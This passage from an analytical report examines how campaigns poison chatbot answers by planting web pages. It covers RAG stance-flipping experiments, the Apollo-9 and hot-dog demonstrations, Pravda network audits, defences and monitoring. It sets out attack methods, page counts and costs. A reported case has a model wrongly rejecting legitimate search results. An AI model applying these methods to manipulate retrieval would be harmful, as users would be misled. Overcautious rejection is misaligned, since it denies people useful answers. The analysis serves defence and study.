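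Users ask about a topic in many ways, and a document that ranks well for one question may not appear for another. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-FlipRAG*, therefore edited documents to suit a set of questions on the same topic. They report an average shift of 0.5 across four subject areas, using the same kind of stance measure. The two papers share several authors and make similar assumptions, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Both assume that the attacker can put edited documents into the collection.

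Both teams also tested whether biased answers changed people's opinions. In *FlippedRAG*, people rated their support for a policy from 1 to 7. Support for genetically modified organisms averaged 5.55 among those who had used the manipulated system, compared with 4.88 in a control group. When the attack favoured opposition, support for the corporate income tax averaged 2.70 instead of 3.59, and support for medical aid in dying averaged 2.66 instead of 4.70. The average difference was 1.2 points, or 20% of the scale's range (own arithmetic). Gong and colleagues report a shift of more than 16% in their user study.

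These are large effects for a short encounter with a chatbot, and all three differences in *FlippedRAG* were statistically significant. But the largest was three times the smallest, so the effect on any other policy is hard to predict from these three topics. The participants also used a system whose answers the attack had already biased. Their responses therefore show how much a successful attack could change opinion, and an estimate for a real campaign would have to multiply that effect by the attack's chance of success.

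### Documents that are true but one-sided

A campaign can shift a model's stance without false claims or specially optimised text. Yang and colleagues added accurate documents that argued for only one side of a dispute. They used 210 questions on 42 contested topics and a collection of about 52,000 documents. For each topic, they added two to seven documents that a language model had written from real sources. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and, after reviewing doubtful cases, judged that all 252 made verifiable claims and took the intended side.

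A separate model scored each answer's stance, here +1 for supporting, 0 for neutral and −1 for opposing. The table gives the average scores for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Documents added per topic | Share of documents on the topic | Average stance, supporting documents added | Average stance, opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
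| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

In a separate test without added documents, the average was +0.043. Seven documents were thus enough to shift the answers from nearly balanced to a 37-percentage-point lead for supporting answers over opposing ones. With seven documents per topic, the answers of four other models shifted in the same directions, though Gemma 4 31B reached only −0.095 when the added documents took the opposing side.

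The added documents had more influence than their share of the collection suggests. At the highest dose, they made up 18.9% of the documents on the topic, but 35% of those the model received when they were supportive and 28% when they were opposed (own arithmetic). The model received only five documents per question, so one or two well-matched additions could change the balance.

The answers in this experiment were probably easier to shift than a consumer chatbot's, for two reasons. The collection had only about 30 documents on each topic before the attack (own arithmetic), whereas the web has thousands on any well-known dispute. The instructions also required the model to use only the retrieved documents and not to refuse because the evidence was limited. An ordinary assistant can draw on its training, set out both sides or decline to take a position.

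### From restaurants to abortion and war

Results on restaurants are a poor guide to how easily an attacker could shift a model's general stance on abortion. A model's training data may contain nothing about brunch in a particular city, so the model has little basis for discounting a page that praises an unfamiliar café. An attacker promoting an invented restaurant also only has to add it to a list of recommendations, without displacing the others. A campaign against abortion has to outweigh opposing arguments that are well represented in the training data.

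Getting retrieved is probably harder as well. For weight-loss supplements, Zhang and colleagues' agents found almost no user-written page that recurred across questions. The researchers attribute this to official health sites and similar sources filling the results. Searches about abortion law would presumably return many pages from newspapers, courts and medical bodies. But the same paper cites work by Mochizuki and colleagues in which about 30% of the citations in chatbots' answers to political questions led to user-generated content.

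Influencing opinion is more like promoting a product when the campaign's aim is narrow. A user might ask which organisations offer advice on an unplanned pregnancy, and the chatbot would list names, as it would for restaurants. A planted name could send that user to an organisation on one side of the abortion dispute without changing what the chatbot says about abortion.

War raises both kinds of question. A model's training data may include years of reporting on why a war began, but nothing about a missile strike that happened last night. For a few hours there may be hardly any reliable pages about the strike, which makes it a data void. During that time, a false claim about who fired the missile could get into chatbots' answers as easily as a fake restaurant. This would become less likely as news organisations published their own accounts, unless the false pages continued to rank above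 them.

The attacker needs little text in every case. Suppose users' questions about a policy lead to 50 different searches, the model reads five results from each, and a typical campaign page ranks among those five for ten of the searches. To supply two of the five results every time, the campaign would need 10 pages (own arithmetic, with assumed numbers), which one person could write in a few weeks. If each page ranked for only one search, the campaign would need 100 pages, and on a well-covered policy most of those pages might not rank for any search. The advantage of the largest attacker is that it can pay for more sites and better search placement, for months if necessary.

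### What the defences remove and what they cost

Researchers have tested several ways to protect a model from planted pages. The table gives the results for the main ones.

| Defence | Measured effect | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop user-generated content (Zhang and colleagues) | Blocks planted text on the listed sites | Report quality fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and sources per report from 12.5 to 10.2 |
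| Tell the model to distrust unfamiliar brands (Luo and Chen) | Fooled rate rose by 10.5 points on average | More fake recommendations |
| Allow only brands the model would name without searching (Luo and Chen) | Removed the fake brand in 95% of cases | Suppressed 62% to 79% of legitimate recommendations |
| Allow only brands found in at least four of ten pages (Luo and Chen) | Removed the fake brand in 90% of cases | Suppressed 52% to 73% of legitimate recommendations |
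| Put editorial pages first and user-written pages last (Luo and Chen) | Removed 17% of fake recommendations | No legitimate recommendations lost |
| Balance supporting and opposing documents (Yang and colleagues) | Brought average stance from +0.37 and −0.33 to about +0.02 | Added about 1.5% to answering time on a graphics processor, or 16% on an ordinary one |

The sceptical prompt raised fooled rates most in the closed models, by 24 percentage points on average and by 44 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luo and Chen think it made the models consider a name they would otherwise have passed over. But Chen, Ren and colleagues found that a different prompt, which told models to check sources and look for manipulation, reduced successful attacks on all three models they tested. On Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6%, while the sceptical prompt in FORGE raised the same model's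 fooled rate by at least 30 points. The opportunity to search again or the prompts' wording may explain the difference. A developer would have to test any such prompt on its own product before relying on it.

A model that readily rejects search results as false can also reject true ones. Chen, Ren and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real framework for building AI agents, and gave it ordinary search results. None of its ten answers was useful, and eight denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate. GPT-5.4 mini answered those questions well, but when the researchers planted three sources for an invented add-on, all ten of its answers recommended installing it. A model that responds as Claude did here might reject a real but little-known campaign group along with the fake ones.

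Dropping user-generated content lowered the measured quality of reports only slightly, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it does degrade reports, because their scoring method was not sensitive to the loss of first-hand experience from forums. That experience is probably worth more in a report on restaurants than in one on export controls, so a developer could reasonably drop forum pages only for political questions. This would not affect a campaign that publishes on its own websites. Neither would Luo and Chen's reordering of pages, which moves only user-written pages to the bottom.

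Filters that look for odd text don't help much against fluent propaganda. The planted passages in the Cornell experiment read more smoothly than real forum posts, so a filter that removed awkward writing would have kept the planted passages and removed posts by genuine users. Having another model check retrieved pages is more flexible, but the researchers estimate that it would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11% if it covered only user-written pages, and by 33% to 61% if it covered everything.

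*FlippedRAG* also tested RobustRAG, a defence that has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. The attack still succeeded on 40% to 47% of topics, compared with 53% to 63% without the defence. RobustRAG works better on factual questions, where a poisoned document usually contains one wrong answer that can be outnumbered by correct answers from other documents. An argument about abortion contains opinions throughout, and several documents on the same side can together sway the combined answer. RobustRAG also needs a separate model call for every document.

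Evidence balancing is the only defence here designed for documents that are true but one-sided. A small classifier labels the retrieved documents. The system then selects two supporting, two opposing and one neutral document, and adds an instruction to weigh both sides. With the highest dose of supporting documents, selection alone reduced the average stance from +0.37 to +0.15, while the instruction alone reduced it only to +0.26. When there was no attack, graders gave balanced answers higher marks for covering the arguments and similar marks for accuracy.

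Even so, this defence limits an attacker's share of the evidence without identifying the attacker's documents. On average, about one of the five documents still came from the attacker. The method also gives two sides equal space on every question, which makes sense for abortion policy but not for whether a particular missile strike happened. In a data void, there may be no opposing documents to select. The system then fills the empty places by search rank, so the attacker's documents can end up in them.

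## What campaigns on live chatbots have achieved

Journalists, marketers and governments have tried to influence chatbots by publishing on the live web, where most researchers avoid testing. Their results provide a rough check on the estimates so far. Few of these cases were measured carefully, and those that were show how often chatbots repeat a campaign's claims, not how much the campaign changed their answers.

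### One reporter and one web page

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He ranked himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that does not exist. This took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of its search results) were repeating his text almost word for word when someone asked about the subject. ChatGPT also named him. Anthropic's Claude did not, though Gizmodo says Claude may only have been slower to pick up the page.

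An effect this fast must come from retrieval, because text takes months to reach answers through pretraining. The subject was also a nearly perfect data void. Google's data showed almost no searches for it, so Germain's page had almost no competition, and the models had no other champion to name. In the FORGE benchmark, too, models were easiest to mislead where they had the least information about the real alternatives.

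Germain's test supports the earlier estimate that one person can write enough text for the retrieval route. It provides little evidence about questions on which other pages compete. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that put herself first, but the chatbot she tried still named Germain. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain attributed this mainly to the other pages that mentioned his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, a page that debunks a claim can make a search system more likely to repeat it, at least for a while. Notopoulos's single failed attempt is weak evidence, but unlike Germain, she had to displace an existing answer.

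Google and ChatGPT stopped repeating Germain's hot-dog claim after the BBC story. When Gizmodo asked Google the same question, the AI Overview said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT made up a list of hypothetical champions and, when pressed, said Germain's claim came from "a single misleading or humorous source". The companies may have corrected only the falsehood that made the news. Germain had also invented some traffic police officers who were good with hula hoops, and when the Scientific American interviewer searched for them, Google's AI Overview described two of them as real.

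Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. On May 15, 2026, Google extended its definition of spam to cover "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The earlier wording, which Search Engine Land reproduces, mentioned only attempts to rank content highly. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the update adds no new rules, and Ticong's *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026) reports that Google says it was already enforcing the rules. The policy gives Google clear grounds to act against a page like Germain's once Google has found it.

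Companies were using the same method before Germain tried it. Gizmodo reports that a brand of cannabis gummies got an AI answer to describe its products as "free from side effects". It also lists answers about Turkish hair-transplant clinics and gold retirement accounts that came directly from press releases. Germain mentioned a study of searches for the best product of some kind, and said that in about 44% of cases ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Some of those products may deserve the recommendation.

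### Apollo-9 and the Chinese GEO trade

On March 15, 2026, China Central Television (CCTV) exposed this business on its annual consumer-rights programme. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) reports that sellers of GEO were promising to make advertisements look like authoritative "standard answers" from a chatbot. To show how it worked, an industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from an online shop and used it to promote an invented smart wristband, the Apollo-9.

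According to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site that carried the report, the program wrote more than ten promotional articles, including invented user reviews and ratings, and posted two of them to accounts the insider had prepared. Two hours later, the insider asked a chatbot what the Apollo-9 was like. The chatbot, drawing on one of the new articles, praised the wristband's "quantum entanglement sensing" and recommended it to older people and health enthusiasts.

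Some retellings make the test sound larger. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes researchers flooding the web with fake reviews, while Huanqiu describes two posts. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes the trade as embedding hidden instructions, but the articles in Huanqiu's account were ordinary promotional writing.

The insider's question also named the product, the Apollo-9 wristband. Hardly anyone else could have written about it, so a search for it was almost certain to return the planted articles. To sell wristbands, a company needs the chatbot to name its product when someone asks which wristband to buy. The demonstration did not test this task, which is harder because the product has to compete with real brands.

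Sellers claim they can influence chatbots' answers. The Cipher Brief reports that a three-month subscription to Liqing or a similar tool costs about $520 to $4,765. One provider told Chinese state media that it had served more than 200 clients and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform, but the article cites no independent test of that guarantee.

Liqing's operator, a Mr Li, was less confident when he spoke to a reporter (Chongqing Shangbao, 2026). He said that a chatbot's answer about phones can include five brands, or ten at most, so many companies cannot get in, and some pay to smear a rival instead. He imagined a company spending several million yuan on this while its competitors spent over a hundred million on advertising. Several million yuan is at least a few hundred thousand dollars, perhaps a hundred times the price of the most expensive subscription (own arithmetic).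 These are a salesman's rough figures, but they are consistent with the expectation that influencing answers costs far more on a subject with many competitors than on one with none.

Writing and posting the articles accounts for little of that cost. According to the personal blog aritang, some Chinese platforms place hundreds of articles a day for a few dozen yuan each. At 30 yuan each, the 100 pages that a policy campaign might need under the previous section's assumptions would cost a little over $400 (own arithmetic), so most of the money must go on getting pages into the search results and keeping them there. According to Huanqiu, one GEO seller told CCTV's reporters that the company had to keep producing content and feeding it to the models in bulk.

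The Cipher Brief reports that some chatbots were still recommending the Apollo-9 a day after the broadcast. That same day, a video creator successfully repeated the trick with another invented product. Chatbots now identify the Apollo-9 as a fake. Aritang attributes this to the news coverage, which became the main source of information on the subject, and not to any new ability to detect planted articles. A campaign that journalists didn't cover would not be corrected in this way.

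There is less evidence about loose groups of volunteers, who would have more people to do the work than Germain did but no paying clients. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' study of activists' junk pages measured what reached a training dataset, but material can reach a dataset without changing a chatbot's answers.

### The Pravda network and two audits that disagree

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. NewsGuard, an American company that tracks misinformation, put it at about 150 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 articles a day (own arithmetic). The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cites 182 domains but only about 155 stories a day. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, counted about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day by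 May 2025, according to Pulse Z. By the larger counts, the network publishes far more than a small group could.

The researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" applied it to this network. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* describes the network's "potential intent" as getting chatbots to reproduce Russian propaganda. John Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, has boasted that his own websites had "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence". He has reason to exaggerate, and it is unclear what the percentage could measure.

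The first widely quoted measurement came from NewsGuard in March 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to Riddle, which dates the audit a year too early, the chatbots refused to answer in 18% of cases and debunked the claim in 48%, and 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to Pravda sites.

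A month later, researchers at Manchester and Bern tested whether the problem was that large. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions in English to the ordinary web versions of four chatbots on April 22. They asked from Britain and Switzerland, putting every question to four separate instances of each chatbot in each country, which gave 416 answers. Their results were very different from the earlier ones, although both studies looked at the same network that spring.

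| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, Claude and Perplexity | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 |
| Questions | Based on false claims the network had spread, with no full list published | Five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on details found in Pravda stories |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
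| Repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% (own arithmetic) | 8% |

Chatbots linked to Pravda pages at fairly similar rates in the two audits, which differ much more on false claims. Most of the disagreement comes from how the chatbots handled those claims or how the auditors scored the answers.

The choice of chatbots probably explains only part of the gap. If each of NewsGuard's ten chatbots gave 45 answers, and the four that both teams tested repeated false claims only 5% of the time, the other six would have had to repeat them in more than half of their answers. Limiting Alyukov and colleagues' results to the five shared questions doesn't remove the gap either. Those questions produced 160 answers, so even if they accounted for all 21 failures in the study, the failure rate would be 13% (own arithmetic). NewsGuard's remaining questions could have been harder,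 but nobody outside the company can check because it has not published them all.

The wording of the prompts may matter more. *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical blog post by flyingpenguin, says the Swiss newspaper NZZ got NewsGuard to confirm that it had written prompts so that the chatbot only had to agree with a falsehood in the question. Such prompts test whether a chatbot will challenge a false premise. Someone who has just read the propaganda might well ask such a question, but the results don't show what a chatbot would tell someone who asked neutrally.

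Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting some answers as repetition when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard had a separate category for debunked claims, so this objection may affect only borderline answers. The scoring in Alyukov and colleagues' study leans the other way, counting an answer as a failure only if the chatbot confirmed the falsehood. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda treated it as one side of "conflicting reports", which is still useful to a propagandist. Counting those answers as failures would raise the failure rate from 5% to about 7% (own arithmetic).

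Their sample is also effectively smaller than the number of responses suggests, because three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same result each time they received a question, so asking eight times added little to asking once. Thirteen questions about one network, asked on one day, can't give a precise rate for Russian disinformation in general. The study does support the narrower conclusion that a third is far too high an estimate for an ordinary user who asks about these claims without leading the chatbot.

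### Grooming or data voids

The two teams also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard blames grooming, in which the network publishes so much that its claims get into training data or search results. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, where a chatbot has few other sources to use. They reason that successful grooming would put Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions, while data voids would put them only in answers to obscure questions.

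Their results fit the second pattern. All 34 answers that linked to Pravda were responses to narrow questions. NewsGuard's five questions produced 14 of them (9% of the answers to that set), and the five questions matched to Pravda stories produced 20 (12.5%). The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none in 96 answers (own arithmetic). Only four answers in the study used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

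The false answers and the links also came mostly from different chatbots. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported disinformation (own arithmetic), while Copilot gave nearly all the links to Pravda. Gemini might have used Pravda pages without linking to them, or learned the claims in training. But nothing in the study connects most of the false answers to the network.

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the grooming claim, that volume alone has changed chatbots' answers about prominent subjects. It is weaker evidence that grooming plays no part. A data void explains why a chatbot uses a bad page, but someone still has to publish the page. A network that translates everything it can find will fill some voids without aiming at them, and it can succeed there even if most of its articles have no effect. ISD treats voids as the target of LLM grooming, not as an alternative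 to it.

Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out a campaign aimed at particular voids, but they doubt it because Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. A network built to exploit voids would presumably concentrate on obscure stories. They also think it unlikely that the chatbots made the claims up, because several chatbots gave the same false answer to the same question and none invented web addresses.

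The Cipher Brief replies that the 2025 audit of Pravda came fourteen months before leaked documents showed a Russian contractor planning explicitly for AI systems. The leak is evidence about intentions in 2026, so it can't show that the audit was wrong about Pravda. But after the leak, it is risky to assume that future campaigns will be as unfocused as Pravda's.

Neither audit isolates the effect of pretraining data. Alyukov and colleagues tested chatbots connected to search engines, and the links in an answer show which pages the chatbot retrieved, not what it learned in training. DFRLab's audit found about 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl but did not test their effect on answers. An assessor could switch search off and ask the same questions before and after a model was trained on the newer crawls. If the falsehoods appeared only in the newer model's answers, training would become a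 more plausible explanation.

### Other Russian sources

Counting links to known Pravda domains misses some of the Russian material that chatbots cite. In ISD's *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Euronews (2025) reports that DeepSeek gave four links to Russian-backed sources at once on two queries. Its answers quoted VT Foreign Policy, a news site that ISD says spreads material from Russian propaganda operations. Grok linked to X posts by journalists from Russia's RT. Neither a filter that blocked RT's website nor an audit that searched only for a fixed list of domains would catch those posts.

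In July 2026, the British think tank Demos followed the claims of a single organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021, and the United States and the European Union have both sanctioned it. It is separate from the Pravda network, so the results are not direct evidence about Pravda.

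For *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine was using the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. They wrote prompts about these claims in English, French and German and put them to five models. They collected 3,000 answers, according to *AI Manipulation*, a 2026 summary by Miller, the lead author.

*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the models rejected or debunked the claims in some way in 52% of answers. In 16.6%, they spread the propaganda by endorsing a claim or presenting the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. The remaining 30.9% dealt with the topic but did not tell the user that the source was under sanctions. Answers in this last group did not necessarily spread propaganda, because an answer can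 omit the sanctions without accepting the claim.

Demos' 16.6% is also not directly comparable with the 5% in Alyukov and colleagues' study. Demos counted an answer as a failure if it treated the foundation's claim as one reasonable side of a debate, and Alyukov and colleagues did not. The subjects differ too. Most of the 50 claims are close to data voids, because the foundation's stories are lurid and few serious outlets have covered them.

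Demos tested GPT-4.1 Mini, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.20 and a model from Anthropic. At least two of these were small, although Miller describes the models as "frontier". OpenAI told Euronews that it had since retired its model, which had been available only through its API and not in ChatGPT. Mistral said the researchers had used a raw model, whereas its ready-to-use product, Vibe Work, has built-in reasoning and context scanning. These objections have some force, so the audit is better evidence about cheap models that other businesses may build on than about what people see in ChatGPT.

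The report also claims that the foundation set up its pages for AI systems to read. According to Miller, 98% of the pages Demos audited set no limit on how much text crawlers could take. Flyingpenguin points out that a standard WordPress plugin produces this setting by default, and that Demos' own page about the report has it too. The setting may help a crawler, but it doesn't show that anyone was aiming at chatbots.

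A more serious objection from the blog is that Demos did not establish whether the models found the claims by searching or remembered them from training, so an assessor can't tell which route the foundation used. The models' answers included 437 different links to a group of connected sites, which suggests that search played a part. But leading questions alone could have produced some of the agreement. Demos could have tested this by inventing 50 equally lurid, unpublished claims and asking about them in the same way. If the models had accepted 10% of those, the foundation could be responsible for only about seven of the 16.6 points (own arithmetic; the 10% is assumed).

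The blog also argues, less convincingly, that the test design seems to produce the 16.6% figure, because NewsGuard got the same figure in a test of falsehoods about an Australian election. Two tests on different subjects can easily get the same percentage by chance.

### What governments pay for

Some states hire contractors to do this work, and leaks and legal filings occasionally reveal what the contractors planned or charged. In June 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation of leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under American, British and European sanctions. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes Project 2026, the firm's plan for a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to influence both people and chatbots.

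*Russia Infiltrates AI and Search Engines With Massive Fabricated News Network*, by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, summarises some of the details. Bloomberg found three sites with altered Russian-language copies of Wikipedia articles about Armenia. According to one document, the campaign had already created about 200,000 web pages for Germany. Staff were to edit 100 articles a month to make them easier to find, and use them to "train" six AI platforms.

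At 100 a month, editing all 200,000 pages would take more than 160 years (own arithmetic), so most of them must be filler or copies. The word "train" is also doubtful. If it means giving the articles to chatbots in conversation, that would not change the answers other people get unless the developers later trained on those chats. The documents come from a contractor that needs to impress its clients, and they are better evidence of what the firm planned than of what chatbots now say.

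The cost of developing one campaign appears in a filing under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government to register and disclose it. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found two invoices from Havas Media, a European advertising agency that works for Israel, in the paperwork of a registrant called Piro. One, dated April 30, 2026, put the cost of developing the project at $900,000. The public file also contains copies of the articles the campaign published.

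The services on the invoice include audience research, scriptwriting, production and distribution planning for digital and social media. The list does not mention chatbots, so $900,000 is not a reliable estimate of what it costs to change a chatbot's answers. The list also includes a performance analysis and a final evaluation. If the campaign recorded how chatbots answered before and after, the client may have better evidence of its effect than any published.

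The filing describes the material as "factual, source-supported informational materials" meant to educate the American public about Israel. If that is accurate, the material is more like the true but one-sided documents in Yang and colleagues' experiment than like Pravda's. Articles about Israel face far more competition on the open web than those documents did in a closed collection, so the same number of articles would probably have much less effect. But auditors who checked only for false claims would miss whatever effect the articles had.

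$900,000 would also buy about 190 three-month subscriptions at the top price quoted for the Chinese tools (own arithmetic). Germain's effort took 20 minutes and no money, and it had the clearest effect of any case here. An assessor can infer little about the result from the money spent in these cases, because the expensive campaigns took on much harder subjects.

### The missing comparison

No published case shows a campaign causing a lasting shift in a chatbot's answers to a well-covered question, measured against a baseline. Germain and CCTV came closest to having a baseline, since no chatbot could have praised their invented contest winner or wristband beforehand. But both chose subjects that no one else had written about, and chatbots stopped repeating the claims after the publicity.

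The audits have the opposite weakness. The war in Ukraine is one of the most heavily covered subjects in the world, but the audits mostly tested obscure claims about it. They also measured each chatbot only once, so they had no baseline from before the campaign.

If ISD's counts are right, the Pravda network's output nearly quadrupled between 2024 and May 2025. A team that had recorded chatbots' answers throughout that period could have checked whether claims the network was pushing became more common in those answers while similar claims it ignored did not. The audits described here started too late for that and did not include claims the network ignored.

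They would also have missed a small shift. If Demos divided its 3,000 answers equally, it had 600 from each model. Even with a matching set from before the campaign and fully independent answers, a sample of 600 could reliably reveal a rise from 50% only if it reached about 58% (own arithmetic, using the sample-size formula given earlier). If a contractor had moved answers about a war by three or four points, the shift would have been valuable to a government, but an audit of this size could not have reliably distinguished it from chance.

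## Finding a biased model or a campaign, and responding

Nobody measured the campaigns in the previous section from the start, so anyone who wants to catch the next one has to start monitoring before it begins. That means watching the places where campaigns publish and regularly asking chatbots the questions a campaign would target. If the answers change, the developer has to examine the model, determine whether someone has manipulated it, and repair it if so.

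### Tracking known networks

Tracking works best on a network that someone has already exposed. The Finnish company CheckFirst runs the *Pravda dashboard* with DFRLab, which shows in near real time how much the Pravda network publishes, in which languages and from which sources. CheckFirst also supplies the data to OpenCTI, a program that security teams use to organise information about threats, so a developer could automatically check pages against it. By November 2026, CheckFirst had recorded more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages, according to its *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026).

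Exposing the network fairly quickly did not stop it. Its German edition began in June 2023, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. About eight months later, VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) reports that the network then added domains and reached more countries during 2024. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, and the network was still publishing 16 months later.

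Tracking still helps developers decide what to leave out of their training data. Almost all of the roughly 40,000 Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl entered the archive after VIGINUM's report, so a developer who followed the trackers could have removed many of them before training. But CheckFirst counts 88 websites, while Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* gives 370, so a developer who blocks every site on one list can't be sure of having blocked the whole network.

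Moderators have also missed some of this material. In March 2025, more than a year after the exposure, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reported that Wikipedia articles in several languages, including 25 entries in Chinese, used Pravda links as sources. Wikipedia's editors usually revert bad edits within a day, but a plausible sentence with a bad source is probably harder to notice than vandalism. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* also concludes that Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts, failed to deal with the network's content.

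Search companies can act faster on a single page once someone points it out. Google and ChatGPT stopped repeating Thomas Germain's hot-dog claim after the BBC exposed it. Developers also publish threat reports about accounts they have banned, including some that used chatbots to write propaganda. These reports can reveal who is behind a campaign, but a group that writes its own text or uses a downloadable model would leave no chatbot activity for developers to find.

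### Blocklists and who decides what counts as manipulation

Developers can buy lists of unreliable sites instead of making their own. NewsGuard sells AI companies reliability ratings of news sites and services, and advertises them alongside its publication *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation*. It also publishes the audits that show chatbots repeating propaganda, so it benefits commercially if the problem looks serious. Its ratings may still be accurate, but a developer should check a sample before relying on them.

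Even an accurate list can exclude more honest sites than dishonest ones, because honest sites are far more common. Suppose 150 of 100,000 news and opinion sites belong to campaigns. A list that catches 95% of those and wrongly lists 1% of the rest would block about 143 campaign sites and 1,000 legitimate ones (own arithmetic, with assumed rates). The legitimate sites would probably include many small or new publishers, because raters have less evidence about them. Giving doubtful sites less weight would do less damage than removing them.

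A list can also be biased by what its makers look for. VIGINUM's task is to find foreign interference, so its reports would not cover a campaign run by a French party or company. A developer who used only such lists would block Russian propaganda and let through domestic propaganda that used the same methods.

One way to limit this bias is to judge a site by how it behaves instead of which side it takes. A reviewer can verify that the Pravda network only copies material from elsewhere without taking a position on Ukraine. This test helps less with a think tank that publishes accurate but one-sided briefings under its own name, or with the articles that Israel's contractor disclosed in its American filing. Blocking those would exclude a viewpoint, so a fairer response is to retrieve evidence from the other side as well.

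Governments are not an obvious choice to judge political bias either. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls for independent checks on political bias in models the US government buys, but concedes that people disagree about what is neutral and that a government's own assessments could easily become politicised. A developer could reduce the suspicion by publishing its list with a reason for each entry and letting sites appeal, though this would also show a campaign which of its domains are on the list.

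### Asking the right questions often enough

Tracking what a network publishes does not show what chatbots repeat, so an assessor has to test the chatbots' answers directly and keep testing them. Volny.centrum.cz reports that when journalists from the German broadcaster NDR put 30 questions to chatbots, only two answers cited Pravda, although its German edition had published more than 800,000 articles.

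NewsGuard has repeated its audit, but the two results are hard to compare. According to Pplware, chatbots repeated the network's claims as fact in 33% of cases in March 2025 and in half of cases in January 2026. The later test covered only five claims. If they differed from the earlier ones, the increase could just mean that the new questions were harder. Asking the same questions in each audit and reporting new claims separately would avoid this problem.

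The test also has to cover more than one language. Journalists at France 24 asked Microsoft's Copilot about a false claim that a Dane had died in an attack on a flight school in Ukraine. Copilot rejected the claim in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. This was one question to one chatbot, but it shows how an English-only audit could miss a falsehood that a chatbot confirms in other languages.

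An even bigger difficulty is choosing the subjects. If a bias affects a fraction f of all topics and an audit asks n questions on randomly chosen topics, the chance that at least one question touches the bias is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a model is biased on one topic in 10,000, a random audit of 2,000 questions has only an 18% chance of including a question on that topic. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 questions. Even then, the auditor might have only one relevant answer, which would look like ordinary variation. Detecting a shift from 50% to 70% takes about 90 answers on the topic, so a random audit would need around 900,000 questions (own arithmetic).

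The auditor can do much better with a list of suspected topics. The same 2,000 questions would allow 100 on each of 20 topics, enough to detect a shift of that size on any of them. Trackers can suggest topics by showing which claims a network is pushing. User complaints can suggest others, including ones no auditor would have thought of. But users are much less likely to report a slightly one-sided answer about export controls than something as glaring as Grok's remarks about South Africa.

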